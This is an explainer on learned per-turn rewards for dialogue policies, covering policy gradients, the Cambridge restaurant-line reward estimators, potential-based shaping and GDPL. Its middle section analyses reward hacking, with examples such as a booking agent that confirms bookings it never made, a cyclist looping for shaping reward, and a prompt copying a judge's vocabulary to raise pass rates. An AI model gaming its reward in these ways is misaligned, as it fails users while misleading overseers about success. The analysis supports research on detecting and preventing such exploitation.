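# Learned per-turn rewards for dialogue policies and how policies exploit them

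## How a dialogue policy learns from reward

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people by voice or text. Its dialogue policy decides what to say next, given the conversation so far. In the telephone information systems of the 2010s, the policy was a small component that picked a move from a fixed list, and other components turned that move into speech. In a chatbot that runs on a large language model, the whole model is the policy.

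Developers can write a dialogue policy's rules by hand, train it to imitate human agents, or use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out replies, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Often the reward has been given only once, at the end of the conversation, based on a result such as whether the caller got the right bus time. One number per conversation gives the policy little to learn from, so researchers have built reward estimators, functions learned from data that can score every reply as the policy produces it. These scores give the policy far more to learn from, but they are only predictions of what people want. A policy trained hard to raise its score may learn replies that the estimator scores highly but people would not endorse.

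### A hotel booking in five turns

For example, a traveller wants to book a hotel. In the first turn she asks for a cheap five-star hotel, and the system replies that none exists and offers one with three stars. In the second she says she would prefer four stars, even at a higher price, and needs parking, so the system finds a moderately priced four-star hotel with a car park. She asks about breakfast in the third turn and gives her dates in the fourth. In the fifth she confirms, and the system makes the booking. The opening follows a booking-agent example in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019).

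A turn is one user message and the system's reply. A session is the whole conversation, here five turns. The state is the information the policy has when it chooses a reply. In Takanobu and colleagues' agent, it consists of the user's latest move, the system's previous move, a record of the user's requirements so far, and the number of matching database entries. When the system picks its second reply, the state includes the four stars, the parking and the number of hotels that fit. The action is the reply. In this agent it is a set of coded moves, such as informing the user that the food is Italian, and in a language model it is the text itself. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action in a given state.

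Chat with a language model fits the same scheme. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the conversation up to the latest user message as what the policy observes, and the user's reaction as what moves the conversation to its next state. The policy cannot observe the user's intention, so it has to work from what the user has typed.

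A common hand-written reward rule gives −1 at every turn to encourage short sessions. At the end it adds 2*L* for success or subtracts *L* for failure, where *L* is the maximum number of turns. Takanobu and colleagues applied this rule to several of their comparison systems, with *L* set to 40. Under this rule, the traveller's five turns earn −1, −1, −1, −1 and 79.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some turn *t* to the last turn *T*, with later rewards usually discounted:

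$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the return from the first turn of the booking is 71.9. A session of the same length that ended in failure would have a return of −43.3. Much of the training of language models on human preferences does not use this discounted sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the standard setup treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, with a single reward and no discount. The sum is needed again when the reply influences what the user says next.

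### Policy-gradient learning

The most widely used training methods for such policies are policy gradients. The policy holds some sessions, and the training program compares each return with the average. Replies followed by an above-average return become more likely, and replies followed by a below-average one become less likely. In a formula:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

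θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, and π is the probability it gives to reply *a* in state *s*. The term with ∇ is the direction to change θ to make this reply more probable. The bracket sets the size of the change and whether it makes the reply more or less probable. *b* is a baseline, such as the average return. Lambert shows that subtracting it makes individual updates vary less without changing the expected update.

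Suppose that in the first turn the policy is equally likely to offer the three-star hotel as an alternative or to book it without asking. It makes the offer, and the session's return is 71.9, which is 30 above the average of 41.9 from that state. If the policy stores one adjustable number per reply, an update with a step size of 0.01 raises the probability of the offer from 50% to 57%. After a few hundred such sessions, the policy rarely books without asking.

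The same update also raises the probability of every other reply in that session whose return exceeds the baseline, including any clumsy answer about breakfast. Working out how much each turn contributed to the result is the credit-assignment problem, and it is the main reason to want a reward at every turn.

### Why training needs simulated users

A policy learning from scratch by trial and error would need more conversations than real users can supply, according to *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016). The paper recommends training the policy first against a user simulator, a program that plays the user, and then letting it improve with real people. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes two kinds of simulator. An agenda-based simulator draws a random goal that the system cannot see, such as a four-star hotel with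 parking for two nights, and pursues it by fixed rules. A data-driven simulator learns from recorded dialogues to generate the user's next message. Many developers now prompt a language model to act as the user instead.

How much an assistant improves depends a good deal on the simulator used to train it. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with the same judge models and scoring rubric, changing only the simulator, and then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement, even though its training reward had risen. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Role-played users tend to be cooperative and predictable, while real users rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

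The problem extends beyond that simulator. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) covers 24 simulators that run on language models and reports a large gap from real behaviour on coding and writing tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) raises the related concern that training may push agents in the wrong direction. When reward rises but real users are indifferent, the cause may therefore be the simulator rather than the reward, and a controlled comparison like Suh's is needed to distinguish them.

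### Where the reward comes from

A hand-written reward rule takes little effort to set up, and anyone can read it. But applying it requires knowing what the user wanted, which a simulator can report and a real caller usually does not. Takanobu and colleagues add that users' goals change during a dialogue, as the traveller's did when she brought up parking, and that an agent penalized for every turn can learn to end the session before finishing the task.

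A person's rating comes closer to the true reward, which is what the designers actually want more of, but people are slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) judged human labels too costly for their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters.

Developers fit the reward estimator to ratings, comparisons or recordings of human agents at work. After that, it uses very little compute per score, and it will score any reply, including kinds that nobody ever judged.

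The commonest type today is the preference reward model, which learns from people's choices between two replies. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. If reply *A* has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and reply *B* has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the model scores the offer of a three-star hotel at 1.4 and the unasked-for booking at 0.4. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), a 73% chance that a person prefers the offer. A gap of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. Lambert points out that only gaps enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and the scores have no natural zero.

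### Measuring how far a policy has moved

An estimator learns from replies that some earlier policy or person produced. The further training carries the policy from those, the less the estimator's record says about its accuracy. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the trained policy π and a reference policy, typically the one from which training began:

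$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats. Suppose the reference policy chooses the offer and the immediate booking 50% of the time each. If training moves this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37 nats. If the reference policy had made the offer only 1% of the time, moving to the same 90% would give a divergence of 3.8 nats, roughly ten times as much. The divergence is therefore most sensitive to replies that were rare and have become common. Many training programs subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

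KL is still a rough gauge. Gao and colleagues caution that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing KL, and that other changes increase KL without affecting the score or the quality.

### When a policy exploits the score

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimisation, means raising the estimator's score without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. For example, an estimator might learn from successful bookings, nearly all of which end with a cheerful confirmation. A policy that confirms bookings it never made would then score well but leave the traveller without a room.

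Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a householder values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot's reward is 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true rewards are 1 and 2. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions avoid such reversals only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them rates all policies equally. Almost any imperfect reward estimator is therefore exploitable in principle, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a given training run will find a policy that exploits it.

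*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The estimated reward must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred when optimising the estimate leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This excludes rewards that were never related to the goal and results that are merely mediocre. It also excludes cases where the score rises but quality doesn't change, which seems too strict for practical purposes because the score is meant to measure quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports one such case in a system for finding defects. A revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the precision of the defect-finding did not change.

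A policy can also give poor replies because it has not yet learned better ones. In that case, the estimator's score is still low or stopped rising early. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified setting that policy-gradient training can stay near mediocre replies for an arbitrarily long time, because the size of each update depends on how often the policy already gives the reply. A common, passable reply can therefore gain probability at the expense of a rare, excellent one. Errors in the estimator can prolong this delay even when the policy isn't exploiting them, while errors that score the passable reply too low can shorten it.

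Suppose the estimator's score equals the true reward plus independent random error, with both the reward and the error normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then always rises with the score, but by less than the score does. If the error varies as much as the true reward, a 2-point gain in score brings an expected 1-point gain in true reward. Similarly, for training on answers that a checker marks right or wrong, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that random marking errors below a threshold slow learning but do not change its end point. Even a systematic error does no damage until the policy produces a reply that triggers it, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a policy too weak to produce that reply cannot exploit the error. A stronger policy trained against the same estimator still might.

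Developers cannot tell noise from exploitation by the estimator's score alone, because the score rises in both cases. They need a second measure, such as human ratings of a sample of sessions. If quality rises more slowly than the score, noise alone may explain the gap. Simple noise of the kind Gao and colleagues describe is not enough to explain a score that keeps rising while quality falls. If quality levels off, the cause is harder to identify, and someone may have to read the conversations.

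### Adding up the scores

Scoring every turn with a learned reward gives five scores for the hotel booking, instead of one for the whole session. A single conversation can then teach the policy to favour replies like a good second one and avoid replies like a poor third one. However, the return is now a sum of estimates, and an error that is harmless in one reply's score may cause problems when the scores are added.

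A preference reward model has no fixed zero, because the human comparisons it is trained on contain no information about which constant to add to its scores. Wahi observes that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. This is true when each output receives one score, but it can fail when scores are summed over a dialogue. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to each of the five replies in a brisk booking and 0.2 to each of the ten replies in a rambling one. Without discounting, the brisk booking has the higher total, 2.5 to 2.0. If 1 is added to every score, the rambling one has the higher total, 12 to 7.5, although every predicted preference between two replies is unchanged.

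## Turning one rating per call into feedback at every turn

In 2015 and 2016 a group at the University of Cambridge trained dialogue policies for a telephone line that recommended restaurants. Callers could choose among about 150 places by food, area and price, then ask for the phone number, address or postcode. At each turn the policy picked one of 20 moves, such as asking for the area or confirming the price range. It lost one point per turn and gained 20 at the end of a successful call, so a ten-turn call scored 10 if it succeeded and −10 if it failed.

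Having only one success mark per call makes credit assignment difficult. If the system misunderstands the area in turn two and corrects it in turn six, a successful ending rewards the mistake as well as the correction. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle a user's emotions, still gives this difficulty as the reason for wanting a reward at every turn.

### How many calls it takes to judge one reply

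Suppose a call has ten turns, and each independently adds 1 to the return or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Each turn has a variance of 1, and because the turns are independent, their variances add, giving the return a variance of 10. The other nine turns contribute 9 of that 10, which is noise when judging a single reply.

Suppose the policy has two possible replies in turn three. The better one adds a point 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time, so their average contributions differ by 0.4. To be fairly confident of the difference, the training program needs to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.2, half its size. The number of calls needed with each reply is the sum of the two variances divided by 0.2². With a correct score for turn three alone, that is 1.92/0.04, or 48 calls. With only the total for the call, it is 19.92/0.04, or 498. If the caller reports only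 success or failure, and success takes at least six good turns, the number rises to about 770.

When each call gets only one rating, longer conversations increase the number of calls needed for training. Su's (2018) doctoral thesis on the Cambridge work, *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, puts the usual length of such calls at six or seven turns, so a perfect per-turn score would have cut the number of calls about sevenfold.

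Estimators are never perfect, and their errors bias the training signal. Suppose one reply is 0.4 worse than another, but the estimator rates it 0.5 too high. The worse reply then looks 0.1 better. More calls reduce variance but not this bias, so they only make training more likely to settle on the worse reply.

Su describes the same trade-off between two kinds of learning method. Monte Carlo methods wait for the full return of the call, which gives no bias but high variance. Temporal-difference methods update after each turn using an estimate of the next state's value, which reduces variance but lets any error in the estimate into the update. *MICA* (2026), a paper on training language models for emotional-support conversations, reports that such errors can accumulate over a long conversation.

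### Spreading the return over the turns

The Cambridge group needed a success rating for each call before they could spread it over the turns. When a system takes real calls, only the caller knows what they wanted. In trials, the group gave paid callers a written task, but callers often forgot part of it. One was supposed to get a restaurant's phone number and address, asked only for the number, and reported success.

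The group first trained a neural network to predict whether a call had succeeded, using the whole call as input. In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), policies trained on these predictions did at least as well as a baseline that had access to each caller's task. The baseline learned only from calls where the caller's rating matched the result of checking the call against the task sheet. According to Su, it took about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones.

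Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, then trained networks to produce a number at every turn. A recurrent network reads a call one turn at a time and carries a running summary forward. Here it read 147 numbers per turn, covering the system's beliefs about what the caller wanted, the latest move on each side, and the turn number. The group compared three designs:

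- A basic recurrent network updates its whole summary at each turn, and has trouble learning connections between distant turns.
- A long short-term memory (LSTM) network adds a memory cell, with gates that control what enters and leaves it.
- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network uses two gates and no separate cell.

All three had the same training target. The outputs *r*<sub>t</sub> for the *T* turns of a call had to add up to its return *R*, and training minimised the squared error:

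$$\text{loss} = \Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^2$$

Nobody labelled individual turns, so the network's outputs only have to add up to the return for the whole call. If a successful five-turn call returns 15, the outputs 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 fit as well as 0, 0, 0, 0, 15. The choice narrows only because one network has to fit thousands of calls, including some that begin alike and end differently. Its outputs therefore tend to follow whatever predicts success, which may not be what caused it. In a simulated call that Su examines, the output rose when the system began giving contact details. A caller who asks for an address has usually accepted the restaurant already, so much of the credit belongs to an earlier turn.

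The networks learned from either 18,000 or 1,000 simulated calls. On test calls, the typical error in the predicted return was 5 to 7 points, and the average return was 8 to 10. That error is a quarter to a third of the 20 points that separate success from failure, though Su finds it encouraging. It measures only the total return, so it can't show whether the network credited the right turns. The LSTM and GRU were slightly more accurate than the basic network in most tests, and the GRU did about as well with 1,000 calls as with 18,000.

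The group chose the GRU and used it to train policies with simulated callers. They compared its rewards with the ordinary reward and with a hand-written extra reward that required knowing the caller's task. After every 50 training iterations, they tested each system on 1,000 calls and averaged the results over ten policies. The GRU's policies learned fastest at the start, but the others had caught up by about 500 calls.

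With paid human callers, the policies that received the extra signal again learned faster early in the 400 training calls. This matters on a live line because real callers have to sit through the policy's early mistakes. But the evidence is thin, since each learning curve averages only three policies and Su and colleagues don't report how many calls were saved.

### Asking the caller only when the prediction is uncertain

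Su found that real callers hang up as soon as they lose patience, while simulated callers continue until the 30-turn limit. A network trained on simulated calls to predict success could learn that failed calls are long, and then mistake an annoyed caller's short call for a success. Su warns that such a mismatch between simulated and real calls may steer the policy towards the wrong objective.

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, avoided the problem by training the success predictor on real callers' ratings while the policy was learning. When a call ended, an encoder network compressed it into 64 numbers. The encoder had learned to do this from 8,565 earlier calls, without needing any ratings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases and also estimates its own uncertainty,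 then compared the call with those that callers had already rated. It produced an estimate μ with variance σ², and turned them into a probability of success:

$$p(\text{success}) = N\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

*N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A larger variance pulls the probability closer to 50%. An estimate of 1.5 gives 91% if the variance is 0.25, but only 77% if it is 3. After the first 50 calls, the program asked the caller for a rating only when the probability was between 15% and 85%, so it would have asked at 77% but not at 91%. Otherwise it used the prediction as the success mark. The model also included a noise term to allow for mistaken ratings.

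The program asked for 454 ratings across three policies and 2,550 calls, or about 150 ratings per policy. Asking every caller would have required more than five times as many. The table compares caller-judged success rates under four ways of deciding whether a training call had succeeded.

| Source of the success mark | Ratings requested | Success, calls 400–500 | Success, calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|---|
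| Caller's rating, if it matched the task sheet | Every call | 85.0% | not run |
| Network trained on simulated calls | None | 89.0% | not run |
| Caller's rating | Every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process | About 150 in 850 calls | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three rows do not differ detectably between calls 400 and 500. The later gap between 87.1% and 90.9% is statistically significant, and Su and colleagues presume that the noise term explains it. A simulation in Su's thesis suggests that the choice of which calls to rate also matters. With 35% of ratings deliberately wrong, a program that asked for a rating when uncertain reached about 93% success, while one that asked after every other call levelled off lower.

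Nearly all of the predictor's mistakes were failed calls that it scored as successes. It scored 2,096 calls without using the caller's rating. Callers judged 204 of these to be failures, and the predictor recognised only 52% of those failures. About 98 failed calls therefore earned the full 20 points for success. A policy that learned to produce such calls reliably could have collected the reward without helping anyone. Nothing suggests that this happened within 850 calls, since callers' own success ratings stayed near 91%.

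This method needs few ratings, but it still produces only one judgment per call, so it does not help with the credit-assignment problem that the 2015 networks addressed.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

The 2015 group could have added the network's outputs directly to the reward, but extra rewards of that kind have often worked badly. In a university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

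The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. When a reply moves the conversation from *s* to *s*′, add the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a session of *T* turns that begins in state *s*<sub>1</sub> and ends in state *s*<sub>T+1</sub>, the discounted extra rewards add up to

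$$[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_T)]$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The policy doesn't affect the state in which a session begins, so if the potential at the end is zero, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>), and the policies keep their order. Likewise, at any later turn, the expected return from every reply available in state *s* changes by −Φ(*s*), so the best reply stays the same.

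Suppose a five-turn call has potentials of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 before the five replies and 0 at the end. Without discounting, the extra rewards are the changes in potential: +1, +2, +2, +1 and −7. They add up to −1, the negative of the first potential. A policy that moves back and forth between a state worth 2 and a state worth 4 gains two points and then loses two, so it earns no extra reward by repeating the loop.

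Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling all of it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Such changes are safe only under further assumptions about the environment.

If the total is unaffected, the gain in speed must come from the timing of the feedback. Klassen observes that the ideal potential is the best policy's expected return from each state. With that potential, the best reply always has a shaped value of zero, and every worse reply brings an immediate expected loss. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding these rewards produces the same updates as starting from estimates of the return that already include the potential. Shaping then amounts to a better starting guess, which fits the simulated results, where the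 advantage had disappeared after 500 calls.

It helps some methods more than others. In the policy-gradient update, which uses the full return, subtracting Φ(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is equivalent to changing the baseline. This can remove variation that is predictable from the state, but the noise from later turns remains. In the ten-turn example, where every turn is an independent coin toss, it would save no calls. The Cambridge policies used GP-SARSA, a temporal-difference method that learns from one turn to the next, so it can use early feedback.

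### Whether the 2015 signal met the conditions

The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state, stay fixed during training, and be zero at the end of a session. The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the one used to train the policy.

The 2015 signal had the form that potential-based reward shaping requires. The group used the GRU's output at each turn as that turn's potential and added only the discounted differences between potentials, with the same discount factor as in policy learning. They finished training the GRU before policy learning, so the same input always gave the same potential. The GRU also took the turn number as an input, which makes the potential vary with time, but *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes on the theory, cites a 2012 extension that covers time-varying potentials.

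It is less clear from the paper whether the potential depended on the state alone. The network's input at each turn included the system's beliefs and a system move, which could be either the previous move or the one the policy had just chosen. The previous move would count as part of the state. But if the input was the newly chosen move, different replies in the same state would have different potentials, and subtracting them could change which reply looked best.

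The paper also gives no rule for the potential at the end of a call. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why one is needed. In its example, an agent chooses between an ending worth 0, with a potential of 1,000, and an ending worth 100, with a potential of 10. With shaping, the endings are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever a session stops removes the problem.

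The 2015 paper relies on an extension of the theorem to systems that cannot observe the state exactly, such as a telephone system with imperfect speech recognition. Grześ points out that the proof of this extension holds only as sessions become infinitely long, unless the final potential is zero. The Cambridge calls were limited to 30 turns.

If the training program left a final potential in place, it probably did little harm. Outputs that add up to 15 over five turns average 3 each. A leftover of that size could change which of two similar endings the policy preferred, but it would rarely outweigh the 20 points for success. The network's outputs also tended to be higher in calls that were going well, so the leftover would mostly have favoured endings that already earned more. The 2015 experiments show faster learning, but they don't establish that the best policy was unchanged.

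Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the underlying reward. If the group had combined shaping with the 2016 success predictor, failed calls that the predictor misclassified as successes would still have received their 20 points. The theorem also doesn't guarantee how quickly training finds the best policy, so a poor potential can slow learning.

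Language-model researchers have since returned to the idea. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of sessions and uses their differences to assign credit to turns. Its potentials come from training data and can change with the policy, so the guarantee for fixed potentials does not directly apply. *EIBench* rewards each reply according to the change it produces in a simulated user's emotional and relationship state. Without discounting, these changes sum to the difference between the user's final and initial states, so a policy would gain nothing by upsetting the user and then cheering them up again.

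Many other per-turn rewards are not differences of this kind, so the theorem does not generally cover them, and their errors can change which policy earns the most reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, includes a method in which a judge model scores each turn. Other examples are rewards learned by telling human dialogues from machine ones and schemes in which a language model divides the credit among utterances.

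## A booking agent guided by a reward learned from human dialogues

The Cambridge networks learned from calls that a caller or a simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Transcripts of people doing the same job have no such labels, but they record what a competent person replied at every point. A reward estimator can learn from them by giving higher scores to replies typical of human agents and lower scores to replies typical of the policy in training. Takanobu and colleagues trained the booking agent in the hotel example this way and called the method Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL). One version of their agent received the learned reward at every turn and another received it all at the end, so the results give some idea of how much per-turn reward helps.

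### The corpus and the agent's choices

The human transcripts came from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations in which one person played a tourist and another the clerk. The conversations cover seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police. The tourists followed written goals, which the instructions encouraged them to change partway through.

The agent communicates in coded moves called dialogue acts rather than in sentences. Each act has four parts: a domain, an intent, a slot type and a value. For example, telling the user that a restaurant serves Italian food becomes *restaurant, inform, food, Italian*. The policy leaves the value blank and the program fills it in from a database, so the agent can recommend a hotel that never appeared in training.

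Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020), in *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, count 166 system acts. A reply can combine several, so the policy in effect makes 166 yes-or-no choices per turn. The state described in the hotel example is a vector of 553 bits. Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, put the number of possible state-reply combinations at about 2<sup>700</sup>. Nobody could write a reward for each combination by hand, and the estimator has to generalise from the tiny fraction that appear in the transcripts.

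### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The answer is not unique, because many policies can explain the same examples and many rewards can explain the same policy (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

The maximum-entropy approach deals with the first ambiguity by assuming that people are more likely to produce a session τ the higher its return *R*(τ):

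$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

A session with a return 2 points higher is then *e*², or 7.4, times as likely. *Z* adds up the same quantity over every possible session, so that the probabilities sum to 1. (Fu and colleagues' fuller version also multiplies in the probability of the user's reactions, which later cancels.)

Fitting the reward means making the human sessions as probable as possible. The direction in which to change the estimator's parameters ω is

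$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\nabla_\omega R(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla_\omega R(\tau)]$$

The first term raises the returns of human sessions. The second lowers the returns of sessions that the current reward makes probable, and it is the hard part, because it averages over all possible sessions. The solution is to train a policy π that produces sessions with roughly the probabilities *p*, and to average over those instead. Bringing π close to *p* means minimising the KL divergence between them, which is the same as maximising

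$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] + H(\pi) - \log Z$$

*H* is the entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are. The policy has no influence on *Z*, so it should maximise its return plus its entropy. Turn by turn, that amounts to a reward of

$$\hat r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where *f* is the estimator's score for reply *a* in state *s*. The second term is a bonus for replies that the policy rarely chooses.

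Suppose a session has one turn left and two possible replies, with scores of 2 and 1. The best policy chooses the first reply 73% of the time and the second 27%. The first then earns 2 plus a bonus of 0.31, and the second earns 1 plus a bonus of 1.31. Both total 2.31, so the policy gains nothing by changing how often it chooses each. Without the bonus, it would always choose the first reply, although people might well use both.

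### One round of training

Before the first round, the policy learns to imitate the human replies. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw some human sessions at random from the corpus.
2. Let the current policy talk to a user simulator and record the sessions.
3. Adjust the estimator to raise its average score on the human pairs of state and reply, and to lower it on the policy's pairs.
4. Score every reply the policy gave, and subtract the logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to it.
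5. Update the policy on these rewards.

Step 3 maximises the difference between two averages:

$$J_f = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s,a)]$$

The method is called adversarial because the policy is trained to produce replies that the estimator scores like human ones, while the estimator is trained to distinguish the two. If the policy offers taxis more often than people do in the same situation, the estimator lowers the score for offering a taxi in the next round. Without this adjustment, the agent learned to repeat itself, as the next section describes.

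Fu and colleagues train the estimator as a discriminator, a classifier that outputs the probability that a reply is human, and obtain the same reward *f* − log π from its output. For stability, Takanobu and colleagues instead train GDPL's *f* directly on the difference in averages. That formula doesn't limit the size of the scores. Shimoyama and colleagues note that its ideal solution is plus infinity for any pair more common among people and minus infinity for any pair more common in the policy's sessions. In practice, the scores stay finite because training is limited, so the size of a score has no fixed meaning.

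Step 5 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits each update. A second network predicts the return from each state, and this prediction serves as the baseline. Once an update has changed a reply's probability by a fifth of its starting value in the rewarded direction, further change doesn't improve the training objective. For example, if a good reply starts at 50%, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 60%.

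### A reward part and a shaping part

The second ambiguity, that many rewards explain the same policy, remains. GDPL borrows Fu and colleagues' way of dealing with it, which is to build the estimator from two networks:

$$f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = g(s_t, a_t) + \gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$$

The terms in *h* have the same form as the potential-based shaping in the previous section, so under that theorem's conditions they speed up learning without changing the best policy. They are meant to account for any credit for mere progress, so that *g* represents only what people want.

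Fu and colleagues proved that *g* recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, *g* takes only the state as input, and each action has a predictable result. They also had an agent learn a reward in a small maze, then moved the wall. With a reward that depended only on position, the agent still reached the goal, but with one that also took the action as input, it followed the old route, which was now blocked.

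GDPL's *g* takes the reply as an input, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In dialogue, a user who reacts differently is the equivalent of a moved wall. A reward learned while the policy talks to one simulator may favor replies that suit only that simulator, and the split might not remove this preference.

### What each part of the method added

Takanobu and colleagues compared GDPL with PPO trained on the hand-written reward described earlier. That reward had the advantage of using the simulated user's actual goal.

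They also compared it with ALDM, an earlier adversarial method from Liu and Lane's *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2018). ALDM's discriminator takes a whole session and estimates the probability that it is a human agent's successful dialogue. The policy receives that probability as a single reward at the last turn. In Liu and Lane's own tests on restaurant search, ALDM raised success by 7.4 percentage points over a policy trained by imitation, while a hand-written reward raised it by 4.2. ALDM needed more than 250 annotated dialogues to help, and training was less steady because the reward kept changing.

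The table shows results from 1,000 sessions with a rule-based simulator. A session succeeds if the agent provides everything the user asks for and every booking meets the user's constraints. The F1 score for information combines recall, the share of requested information that the agent gave, with precision, the share of the information it gave that was requested.

| Training reward | Turns | Information (F1) | Constraints matched | Success |
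|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (PPO) | 9.8 | 83.3% | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Whole-session discriminator (ALDM) | 12.5 | 81.2% | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| GDPL, all paid at the end | 7.5 | 88.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| GDPL with Fu's discriminator, paid every turn | 7.9 | 93.2% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| GDPL, paid every turn | 7.6 | 95.0% | 83.9% | 86.5% |
| Human agents, from the transcripts | 7.4 | 66.9% | 95.3% | 75.0% |

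GDPL beats PPO by 27.4 points. Giving the policy the learned reward only at the end of a dialogue accounts for 17.3 of those points, and giving it at every turn adds the other 10.1.

The 10.1-point gap is the better measurement because both versions add up the same kind of score over the same turns and differ mainly in timing. Their estimators also differ somewhat, since each trained alongside its own policy. With 1,000 test sessions per version, the gap is about six times its standard error. That standard error accounts for chance in the choice of test sessions but not for variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure per method.

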